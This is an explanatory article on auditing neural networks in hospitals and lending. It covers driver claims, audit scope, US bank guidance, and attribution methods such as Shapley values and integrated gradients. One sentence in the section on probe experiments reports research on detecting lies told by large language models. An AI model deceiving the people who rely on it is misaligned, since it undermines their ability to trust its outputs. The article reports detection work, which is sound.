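# Auditing neural networks in healthcare and lending: what an audit can show about why a model gave its output

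## What an audit is asked to show, and what counts as a driver

An audit of a neural network is a structured examination of a trained model, or of the system around it, that produces findings other people can check. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training sets by fitting the function to past cases. Hospitals use these models to read scans and predict which patients will deteriorate, and lenders use them to estimate who will repay. Nobody writes down the rules that the trained function follows, so someone has to examine the model when a patient, a regulator or the institution wants to know why it gave a particular output.

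In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) say that a clinician or regulator wants to know what a prediction model computes, where it is wrong, and whether its unexpected patterns are real. Each question requires a different source of evidence, but auditors often combine them by asking for the model's "drivers". A driver is a factor that influenced a model's output, and "influenced" has at least five meanings in practice.

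### The models and the people who examine them

Image classifiers take the pixel values of a scan and return a score for a finding such as a fracture or a bleed. Most AI products that US regulators authorise for medical use are in radiology. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations by the Food and Drug Administration up to the end of 2025, including 331 in that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of authorisations from 2023 to 2025. These figures can include more than one version of the same device, and an authorised device may have few users.

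Risk scores combine age, diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs from the electronic health record into an estimate of how likely an event is, such as a readmission or a sudden decline. In 2024, 71% of nonfederal US acute care hospitals ran predictive models inside their record systems, up from 66% a year earlier, according to Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. About nine in ten of those hospitals used them to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks. Four in five had models from the company that supplied their record system, and half had built some of their own. The survey counted any statistical or machine-learning model that classifies people or scores their risk, so it gives no separate figure for neural networks.

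Credit underwriting models rank applicants by their chance of default. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) lists the usual inputs as payment history, the share of available credit already in use, the length of the credit history, the mix of accounts and recent applications for credit. Many lenders still use logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted inputs. Others use large collections of decision trees, or neural networks. All of these turn inputs into a number, and the same questions apply to each, though a neural network is harder to understand by inspection. Banks generally train underwriting models in one go and leave them unchanged until the developers release a new version, so an auditor has a fixed model to examine.

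*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against a set standard, and distinguishes internal audits from external ones. Outsiders tend to distrust internal audits, partly because organisations seldom publish the results. Banks divide the work among three "lines of defence": the business staff who own the model, the risk and compliance staff who validate it independently, and the internal auditors who check the work of both. Hospitals' arrangements vary more. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, two-thirds of hospitals gave a dedicated committee or task force responsibility for evaluating predictive models, often alongside department heads or senior executives.

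External examiners include regulators, researchers and certification bodies, and some never look at a model. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, offers a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI that covers governance, data management and monitoring. The programme does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A hospital could therefore hold the certificate without knowing what its patient deterioration score relies on.

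### Why accuracy says little about reliance

In 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive models evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, the property hospitals check most often. The check compares the model's outputs with labels on cases kept out of training. A label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, and it may differ from the outcome people care about. For example, the label for a deterioration model may be "transferred to intensive care", which depends on whether a bed was free as well as how ill the patient was.

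A good score on such a test shows that the outputs track the labels, but not how they do so. The test cases usually come from the same hospitals or the same lender as the training cases, so an accident of record-keeping that correlates with the label in training also correlates with it in the test. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

Even without accidents, models that rely on different inputs can be equally accurate. FinRegLab describes a lender whose data contain near-duplicates, such as the highest limit on any bank card the applicant may use and the highest limit on any card for which the applicant is personally liable. Suppose the two figures are the same for 95 of every 100 applicants. A model that uses the first figure and a model that uses the second treat those 95 people identically, and if they make equally many mistakes on the other five, they are equally accurate. But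 the first model rates a student who is an authorised user on a parent's card as a good risk, while the second rates the same student as an unknown.

The same data and design can produce many distinct models with equivalent test performance. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce such models. A finding about drivers therefore applies only to the model version that was audited, and a retrained version needs its own audit even if its accuracy is identical.

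### What the auditor sees, and on what scale

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity as it processes a case. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) adds a third category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and deployment records, and argues that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing which access the auditor had. The weights completely determine the function the model computes, but they contain no record of what later happened to any patient or borrower, and some claims can be checked only against that record.

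Many risk models add up effects in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of an event. A 20% risk has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.39. Adding 1 on this scale raises a 20% risk to about 40%, but a 2% risk only to about 5%. If an auditor reports that an input "adds 1.0 to the log-odds", that figure describes the model precisely, but the reader also needs the patient's starting risk to work out how much the input changed it.

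A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, such as a ranked list of reasons or a coloured overlay on a scan. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. A plausible explanation can be faithful to the model without being true of the world, or true of the world without being faithful. For example, an overlay that highlights a shadow on the lung is right about the patient if the shadow is pneumonia, but it is unfaithful if the classifier responded to a marker in the corner of the film instead.

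### Five claims about a driver

An auditor who reports that something "drove" an output may be making any of these claims:

1. Sensitivity: the output changes when this input changes.
2. Contribution: this input contributed most to this decision, relative to a stated comparison.
3. Hidden information: the model uses a concept or proxy that nobody supplied as an input.
4. Decision: the final decision, including rules and human review, turned on the model's output.
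5. Real-world relationship: the relationship that the model uses holds among real patients or borrowers.

People who ask for reasons rarely specify which of these they want. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons, and this notice is closest to a contribution claim. An examiner looking for discrimination cares about hidden information. A family asking why a hospital sent a patient home wants to know about the decision, and may care about the model only as part of it.

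#### Sensitivity

In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes one value in one person's record, leaves the rest alone and runs the model again. If f is the model, x the original record and x′ the altered one, the auditor claims that f(x′) differs from f(x), and the difference is the size of the effect. In medicine, a stroke model's predicted risk of death might rise from 12% to 19% when the auditor changes the patient's age from 70 to 80. In lending, the predicted chance of default might fall when the auditor lowers the share of credit in use from 90% to 30%.

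Changing one input in a record and rerunning the model shows how the output responds to that change. The test requires black-box access but no outcome data, and anyone with the same version of the model can repeat it. The result applies only to that record and that change. A recent missed payment may move the score a lot for someone who uses their credit card every week and hardly at all for someone who rarely uses it.

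A finding that an input did not matter needs more care than a finding that it did. Suppose a model raises an alarm if blood pressure is low or if lactate, a chemical sign of poor circulation, is high. If a patient has both, correcting either value alone leaves the alarm on, so an auditor who changes one input at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination would solve this, but forty yes-or-no inputs have more than a trillion combinations, so in practice the auditor tests a sample. Some altered records also describe people who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The model still returns a number for such a record, but it is hard to see what an actual applicant could learn from it.

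#### Contribution

Which input contributed most to a prediction depends on the reference population, the group the auditor compares the person with to explain the prediction. In a toy credit model, each percentage point of available credit in use adds 0.03 to the log-odds of default, and each year of credit history subtracts 0.1. An applicant uses 60% of the available credit and has two years of history. The table compares this applicant with two reference populations.

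| Reference population | Average credit in use | Average history | Contribution of credit in use | Contribution of short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50% | 10 years | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Approved applicants | 20% | 10 years | +1.2 | +0.8 |

The main reason for the high score is a short credit history in the first row and heavy use of credit in the second, although the model, applicant and prediction are the same in both. In medicine, too, the main reason can change with the comparison group. For an 84-year-old with drowsiness after a stroke, age may contribute most to the predicted risk relative to the average patient, but it contributes nothing relative to other 84-year-olds.

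The evidence for a contribution claim therefore consists of the model, a stated reference population and a stated rule for dividing the difference among the inputs. In the toy model, the division is subtraction. When inputs interact, the auditor has to choose a rule, such as Shapley values, which average an input's effect over the orders in which inputs could be added. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rest on assumptions, and that a ranking is meaningful only alongside the assumptions behind it.

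A contribution is also a poor measure of how sensitive the score is to an input. If an applicant's credit use equals the group's average, its contribution is zero, no matter how much the score would change if that use went up.

#### Hidden information

After a characteristic is removed from a model's inputs, the remaining inputs can still carry information about it. An input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about something the model does not receive is called a proxy. A chest X-ray classifier without a hospital field may still detect traces of the scanner in the image and give higher scores to images from a hospital that treats sicker patients. A credit model without an age field still receives the length of the credit history, which is short for nearly all young adults.

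An auditor needs two pieces of evidence to show that a model uses a characteristic not recorded in its inputs. The auditor must first show that the characteristic can be predicted from the inputs or from the model's internal activity, and then that altering or removing this information changes the score. Auditors sometimes stop after the first test, which is easier, but a network's internal activity can contain information that does not affect the output. The auditor also needs to obtain the characteristic from another source for at least a sample of people.

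The lending example is further complicated because length of credit history may predict repayment independently of age. If it still predicts default among people of the same age, there is some justification for using it apart from its link to age. An auditor needs repayment records to test this.

#### Decision

A model's output is often one step in a longer process. FinRegLab describes a lender that approves everyone with a score of 700 or more, rejects everyone below 600 and sends the rest for further analysis. If the lender also refused anyone with a recent bankruptcy, an applicant with a recent bankruptcy and a score of 580 would have been refused at any score. An auditor could explain the 580 faithfully and still get the reason for the refusal wrong. In a hospital, a deterioration alert may arrive after a nurse has already called the emergency team.

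To show that a model's score changed a decision, an auditor needs the score, the thresholds and rules in force that day, any override, and the time of each step. Access to the model alone, whether black-box or white-box, is not enough. If the process is fully automatic, the auditor can replay it with a different score and see whether the decision changes. A clinician's judgement can't be replayed, so the best evidence is a comparison between similar cases in which staff did and did not see the score, ideally assigned at random.

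#### Real-world relationship

An audit may show that a stroke model's predicted risk jumps when systolic blood pressure passes 180, but this doesn't establish that patients' actual risk jumps there. The model may have fitted noise or a quirk of one hospital's records, and a faithful explanation of the model will reproduce that error. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. A refused borrower needs an account of the particular model the bank used, however odd that model is. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to understand the disease, which many different models may describe equally well.

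The evidence has to come from outcomes for people whose records were not used in training, with enough of them to tell a pattern from chance. Even then, it shows only an association. Hospital patients who receive a visit from a chaplain may die at a higher rate than others, and a model could make accurate predictions from that fact, but cancelling the visits would not prevent those deaths. Similarly, borrowers who use little of their credit may default less often, but an applicant who pays down a card to qualify for a loan has not necessarily become a safer borrower. Claims about the effect of an intervention need an experiment, or assumptions strong enough to replace one.

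Lenders have another gap in their data because they observe repayment only on the loans they made, and their earlier underwriting already screened those borrowers for risk. A relationship may hold well among approved borrowers but fail among rejected applicants, for whom the lender's own records contain no repayment outcomes.

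## Scope of the audit and the access it needs

Before running any test, an auditor has to settle which question the audit will answer, which model version, surrounding decision process and population it will cover, which records of past use it will draw on, and what access the auditor will have. These choices determine which claims the audit can support about why the model gave its outputs. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix, because a hospital can't log last year's alerts retroactively, and a lender may no longer have last year's model.

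### Turning a complaint into a testable scope

Suppose young applicants complain that a lender's new credit model is unfair to them. One audit could test how sensitive the score is to credit history, another whether the model contains hidden information about age, and a third how the score affects decisions. All three could be accurate and reach different conclusions, so the auditor and the client need to agree in writing which claim the audit will test.

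They also need to agree how large an effect must be to count. Many inputs to a neural network change the output at least a little, so without a threshold an auditor could call almost any of them a driver. For a lender, a sensible threshold might be a change that turns an approval into a refusal.

The auditor then identifies the model that produced the disputed outputs, including the steps that prepare its data. If new software crops a scan differently or fills in a missing income another way, the output can change even though the network's weights stay the same. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026), a review of clinical systems, recommends that hospitals treat every model update as a formal change, with version control, documented approval and a way to return to the earlier version. If nobody recorded the version, an auditor can show what the current model does, but not that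 it produced the disputed outputs.

A score usually affects a decision through a cut-off, so an audit of the scores alone can miss problems that arise at the cut-off. *Holding artificial intelligence to account*, a 2022 editorial in The Lancet Digital Health, describes an audit of a hip-fracture detector in which Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a fall in sensitivity, the share of real fractures that the system flags, at the prespecified cut-off. A system can rank patients equally well at two hospitals and still miss more fractures at one of them. If scores at the second hospital are 0.10 lower and the cut-off is 0.50, the system misses every fracture there that would have scored between 0.50 and 0.60 at the first. The cut-off also determines which inputs matter to the decision. An input that moves a score from 0.20 to 0.40 doesn't change the patient's result, but one that moves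 it from 0.49 to 0.51 does.

Staff can also overrule a model, and without a record of overrides, an auditor can't distinguish a decision that followed the model from one a clinician made in spite of it. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* describes COMPOSER, an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its designers gave staff a standard set of responses to each alert, and nurses dismissed 5.9% of alerts over five months. That figure doesn't show how many of the other alerts changed a patient's treatment.

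The test cases have to represent the population, meaning the group of people the findings cover. A chest X-ray model may respond to different features in images from portable and fixed scanners, so results from one kind of image may not apply to the other. *Machine Learning for Health* (2021), an overview of algorithm auditing, points out that auditors often cannot check for such differences because the data lack details such as the type of device. Everyday use is no substitute for representative tests. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. The model then missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes in a test on 38,455 hospitalisations. Clinicians see one alert at a time, so they could hardly have noticed this from their own patients.

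Logs connect the model's output to what people did with it. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (2026) examines version 2.4 of a fracture detector at Lillebaelt Hospital in Denmark. The software adds a marked copy of each X-ray at the end of the set of images, where clinicians see it if they scroll that far. The researchers couldn't tell whether clinicians had used the software in any individual assessment. An auditor with the same records could establish what the software displayed, but not that it changed a particular diagnosis.

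*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), which tested software for reading prostate biopsies, lists records that an auditor would need, including the model version, the scanner conditions, the software's output, the pathologist's final diagnosis, whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the output, and why. A lender needs equivalent records, along with the applicant's data from the day of the decision. Balances and payment records change every month, so a new credit report would give the model different inputs. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability, which depends on such records, from explainability. A system can have either one without the other. For example, a hospital may use a simple, transparent score but not record when staff looked at it.

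The auditor states what access the audit had and how many tests it ran, because a negative finding means little otherwise. If an auditor changes one input in 50 randomly chosen records and no decision changes, the same change could still alter the decision for up to about 6% of the population, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 records, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

### The hospital template and its successors

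*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) gives hospitals a procedure for making these choices. It adapts a framework that Raji and colleagues designed for organisations auditing their own AI, and uses the hip-fracture detector as its example.

The auditors begin with the system's intended use and its intended impact. Medical device regulators already require a statement of intended use. The detector's intended use was to find fractures at the top of the thigh bone, and a positive result would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team. Its intended impacts included faster surgery and less unnecessary imaging. The developer knows the approved use, but the hospital can better define the impact, because two hospitals may install the same software for different reasons.

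The auditors next map the system and the clinical task, including the steps before and after the software runs. They list the ways each step could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how easily staff would catch the failure. For the hip-fracture detector, they scored severity and likelihood from 1 to 4 but left out ease of detection because staff could not easily catch most of the failures in the existing workflow. Liu and colleagues warn that these scores are for setting priorities and do not measure safety.

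The auditors then collect documents and data: the model version, a summary of its design, earlier evaluations, and a diagram of how data travel from the scanner to the model. Liu and colleagues give the complete training data a low priority, because errors on training cases often have little to do with errors in use. They ask instead for a "datasheet" that describes how the developers collected and labelled the data. Auditors may be able to suspect a shortcut from the datasheet alone. In Liu and colleagues' example, brain scans from different hospitals differ measurably before processing, which could let a model recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

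Testing starts with the model's errors. The auditors of the hip-fracture detector noticed that many of its errors involved abnormal bones or joints, so they labelled all such cases in the test data. The detector was wrong in 50% of them, compared with 2.5% of cases overall. An overall error rate can easily hide such a problem, because a group that makes up 1% of patients and has a 50% error rate adds only half a percentage point to the total. This finding shows where the detector fails, but not which feature of an abnormal bone misleads it. Liu and colleagues include such questions in the audit's scope, because they count a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it through a flawed process.

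After testing, each party's response depends on what it can change. A developer can retrain the model or move the cut-off. A hospital can add human checks, exclude some patients or stop using the system. It can also agree in advance to switch the system off if performance falls below a set minimum. The auditors write up their findings and plan a further audit.

Liu and colleagues thought auditors could get most of the benefit of white-box access by sending new cases to the model and reading its outputs. Two years later, Casper and colleagues argued that they could not. Who is right depends on what the audit is meant to find out. A hospital can discover that the detector does poorly on abnormal bones by checking its outputs against a set of labelled scans, but may need access to the model's internals to find out what causes the errors.

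In *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 documents, 17 of which dealt with audits. The recommended audit steps they described still closely matched those of the 2022 procedure. They found no harmonised guidance on which roles an audit team must include, and no formal requirement on how often to audit. Two hospitals could therefore both report an "algorithmic audit" after doing very different amounts of work.

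*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) describes three programmes from the American College of Radiology. AI-LAB lets hospitals evaluate models on their own data, Assess-AI monitors how algorithms perform in use, and ARCH-AI is a quality framework for buying, running and monitoring them. Duke Health in North Carolina reviews clinical algorithms at checkpoints, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. The review includes a "silent evaluation", in which a model runs on current cases before it influences care. This gives an auditor outputs that clinicians haven't acted on, so treatment prompted by the model cannot distort the outcomes.

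*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) reports that in 2024, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after installing it, and most of those had no continuous check for drift, a gradual change in data or performance. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence from systems in routine clinical use. Hospitals have more advice on how to audit a model than evidence about which procedures catch problems.

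### What US bank supervisors expect

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued detailed model risk guidance for US banks, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

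The agencies kept the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need technical knowledge, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. A skilled validator might lack independence if they report to the model's developers, and would lack standing if nobody had to respond to their reports.

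Under SR 26-2, validation has three components:

- Conceptual soundness: whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of data make sense, and whether the developers tested it properly.
- Outcomes analysis: how the model's outputs compare with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change.

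Evidence about what drives a model's output belongs mainly under conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that a theoretical assessment may be impractical for some models, and suggest "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models instead. They don't specify an interpretability method or say how faithful an explanation has to be. A bank could therefore include a ranking of its neural network's inputs in the validation file without testing whether the ranking is right.

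The agencies' definition of a model also affects the audit's scope. It covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, and excludes deterministic rules not based on such theory. A lender's automatic refusal of anyone with a recent bankruptcy may therefore go unexamined, even if the bank thoroughly validates its credit score. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so an auditor who wants to explain a refusal to the applicant needs to look beyond the validation file to the separate rules on adverse action notices.

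Many banks buy models from vendors that withhold the code, data or methodology. The agencies say the same principles apply to these models, so a bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, monitor it, compare its outputs with outcomes, and document any customisation. The guidance gives a bank good grounds to ask a vendor for information, but doesn't oblige the vendor to hand over the code. If the vendor refuses, the bank can still send the model test applications to support claims about its sensitivity, and track repayment to support claims about its accuracy, but it can't examine the model's internal activity for a hidden proxy.

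The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks with unusually complex or widespread models. They exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, such as a language model that summarises an applicant's bank statements. They also exclude agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The guidance covers other AI models, including neural networks that only score loan applications.

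SR 26-2 is also non-binding. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, but the agencies can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. An auditor can use the guidance as a checklist but can't treat every departure as a breach.

In its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Later that year, the OCC gave examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The listed uses include credit decisions. The framework covers model risk management, vendors, documentation and independent challenge, so examiners now have a starting point for some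 of the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, including many below the $30 billion mark, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### How access, queries and computing power trade off

Model owners often resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, citing trade secrets and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much an auditor loses without this access, and whether more queries or computing power can make up for the loss.

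The researchers replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They then varied the probe's access, data and compute independently. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's yes-or-no prediction. Higher levels added the raw score behind the prediction, then the activity of the model's internal layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data was the number of queries to the model, and compute was the probe's size, measured by its number of adjustable parameters. The researchers trained probes with every combination to find which combinations performed equally well, and so how much of one resource could replace another.

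#### Estimating a gap between groups

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference between two groups in how often a model gave a positive prediction. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five inputs, one of which recorded group membership. During training, they rewarded some classifiers for a large gap and penalised others for one, so that the gaps varied widely. They trained the probes on 1,155 classifiers and tested them on 253 others. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries, and the probes ranged from about 500 to 200,000 parameters.

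Data and compute improved the estimates most. Larger probes reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Greater access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. When the true gap is 0.15, reducing the error by 0.10 can make a useless estimate usable, but reducing it by 0.01 makes little difference.

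The gap in approval rates between two groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it. Suppose an auditor without a probe compares approval rates in random samples of 50 people from each group, and both rates are near 50%. The standard error of the estimated gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 0.10. Reducing it to 0.02 takes 1,250 people in each group. At least for this question, a lender that wants to protect its weights could reasonably offer an auditor more queries instead of access to them.

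#### Checking that a response is genuine

Goyal and colleagues then tested whether a probe could distinguish a model's real response to a query from a reported response that the model had actually given to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers for this experiment and tested the probes on classifiers and queries not used in the probes' training. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.50 is no better than chance.

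Probes given only predictions stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. An auditor can't tell whether a reported "refuse" belongs to this applicant without already knowing how the model treats such applicants. Access to the model's internals helped, as the approximate averages below show. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| What the probe could see | Average AUROC |
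|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.50 |
| Raw score | 0.58 |
| Internal layer nearest the output | 0.64 |
| Middle internal layer | 0.64 |
| Internal layer nearest the input | 0.69 |

More queries improved the results up to about 100 per model, but making the probes larger than the smallest sizes rarely helped. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps details of the query that later layers discard. Even so, with an average of 0.69, an auditor would miss many false responses, so internal access is a poor substitute for running the model directly.

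The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Using the internal layer nearest the output raised AUROC by an average of 0.13, and using layers further from the output added little.

The classifiers in the fairness and response-checking tasks had only five inputs and three small internal layers, while a hospital's image classifier may have millions of weights. All the data for these tasks were simulated. The researchers also trained their probes on hundreds of similar models with known answers, which an auditor of one bank's model would not have. Better methods might let auditors learn more from the same access, and the experiments did not test access to weights or training data. For these reasons, auditors shouldn't treat the exact figures as a standard. The result for fairness gaps is the most likely to apply to larger models, because a fairness gap is a difference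 in a model's outputs, whatever the model's size.

### Protecting the evidence

If the organization being audited controls the model, the records and the test cases, it can influence what the auditor finds. Auditors can take precautions that reduce this risk without accusing anyone of bad faith. These precautions also catch honest mistakes, such as a hospital sending the wrong software version.

The model's owner first gives the auditor, or a trusted third party, a copy of the model that nobody can alter during the audit. Both sides record the copy's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. The hash shows whether the file has changed, but not whether the institution used it for real decisions. To check this, the auditor draws past cases at random from the logs, runs them through the copy and compares the results with the recorded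 outputs. If a different version produced 1% of the recorded outputs, and its outputs differ from the copy's, a random sample of 300 cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch.

That check depends on complete logs. The institution should have logs from before the audit began, preferably stored where the model's developers can't edit them. An auditor can compare the number of logged decisions with an independent count, such as the number of loan applications received or scans taken. If a lender received 10,000 applications and logged 9,400 scores, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 600 before treating the log as a fair sample. Applicants may have withdrawn some of them, or the lender may have rejected some under a policy rule before running the model.

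The auditor should also choose the test cases. If the developer supplies them, the findings cover only those cases, and nobody outside the company knows how it selected them. An auditor can instead draw a random sample from the institution's full records, add cases that test a specific suspicion, and write down the selection method before seeing any results. The developer doesn't need to see the cases in advance. Liu and colleagues asked developers to provide a web portal or programming interface that would let hospitals run such tests on their own patients' data.

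A hospital or bank has the most leverage over a vendor before signing the contract. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* advises hospitals to settle data access, software versioning, update policies and auditability at that stage. A bank buying a credit model could ask for the same terms, and for the right to keep a copy of each version for as long as borrowers can dispute its decisions.

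## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The standard way for an auditor with a fixed copy of the model to support a contribution claim is with an attribution, a set of numbers that divides one prediction among the model's inputs. There are several attribution methods, and their results can differ for the same applicant even when none contains a mistake.

A credit model small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens. It has two yes-or-no inputs: u is 1 if the applicant uses most of their available credit, and d is 1 if they recently missed a payment. The score is the log-odds of default:

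score = −2 + 2u + 1.5d + ud

The last term adds 1 only when both problems are present, so together they add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5.

| Applicant | Score | Predicted chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | −2.0 | 12% | Approve |
| Missed payment only | −0.5 | 38% | Approve |
| High credit use only | 0.0 | 50% | Approve |
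| Both problems | 2.5 | 92% | Refuse |

These figures keep the arithmetic simple, though no real lender would approve people with a 50% chance of default. An applicant with both problems scores 2.5, is refused, and wants to know the main reason.

### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a model, an auditor treats the inputs as the players and the gap between an applicant's score and the score of a reference record as the proceeds. Starting from the reference record, the auditor switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time and notes how much each switch changes the score. When inputs interact, these changes depend on the order of the switches, so the auditor averages each input's change over every possible order.

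The reference is someone with neither problem, whose score is −2. If the auditor changes credit use to high first, the score rises by 2, and the missed payment then adds 2.5. In the other order, the missed payment adds 1.5 and high credit use then adds 3. Averaged over the two orders, high credit use adds 2.5 and the missed payment adds 2.0, which together account for the full gap of 4.5. High credit use is the main reason for the gap.

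For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the amount that i adds to the score when it joins S.

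Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of these properties, known as axioms:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole gap between the two scores. Many authors call this completeness.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set receive equal contributions.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the score receives zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two models' scores, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the two models.

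Shapley values are less objective than the proof suggests, because the proof takes v(S) as given, and v(S) depends on what the auditor substitutes for the inputs outside the set. Suppose the reference is instead someone with high credit use and no missed payment, who scores 0. The applicant's credit use matches the reference, so it contributes 0, and the missed payment accounts for the remaining 2.5 and is now the main reason.

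If the reference is a group, the contributions are averages over its members. In a group where nobody has missed a payment and a share s have high credit use, credit use contributes 2.5(1 − s) and the missed payment contributes 2.0 + 0.5s. Credit use contributes more when s is below one in six, and the missed payment contributes more when s is above it. Two lenders whose groups fall on opposite sides of that share will report different main reasons for the same applicant. Lenders differ in the group they choose, and many use approved applicants.

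The computation needed for exact values grows quickly, because the number of sets doubles with each extra input. Twenty inputs have about a million sets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. A shortcut gives exact values for certain models built from decision trees. For neural networks, auditors usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders or sets, often with the SHAP software package. With randomly drawn orders, halving the error requires four times as many orders, so two close contributions can switch rank between runs unless the sample is large.

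### Integrated gradients

Lenders that use neural networks tend to prefer a method called integrated gradients, according to FinRegLab. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input, each showing how fast the output would change if that input rose slightly. Developers already calculate similar slopes to train a network. One calculation gives the slopes for every input, so computing time grows much more slowly with the number of inputs than it does for Shapley values. The method normally requires white-box access, and it doesn't work on decision trees, because their output changes in steps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

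The slopes at the applicant's own record can be misleading. If a network already predicts default with near certainty, a small change in any input hardly moves the probability, so every slope is close to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) solves this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a reference record x′, called the baseline, to the applicant's record x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

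Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. The integral is the average slope along the line, and multiplying it by the change in the input gives that input's contribution.

In the credit model, with an applicant who has neither problem as the baseline, both u and d equal α along the line. The slope for credit use is 2 + α, which averages 2.5, and the slope for the missed payment is 1.5 + α, which averages 2.0. These averages match the Shapley values, but partly by coincidence. Suppose the last term were u²d instead of ud. Every real applicant would get the same score, since 0² is 0 and 1² is 1, so the Shapley values would not change. The integrated gradients would become about 2.67 and 1.83, because they also depend on the model's scores for fractional inputs, such as half a missed payment, that no real applicant has.

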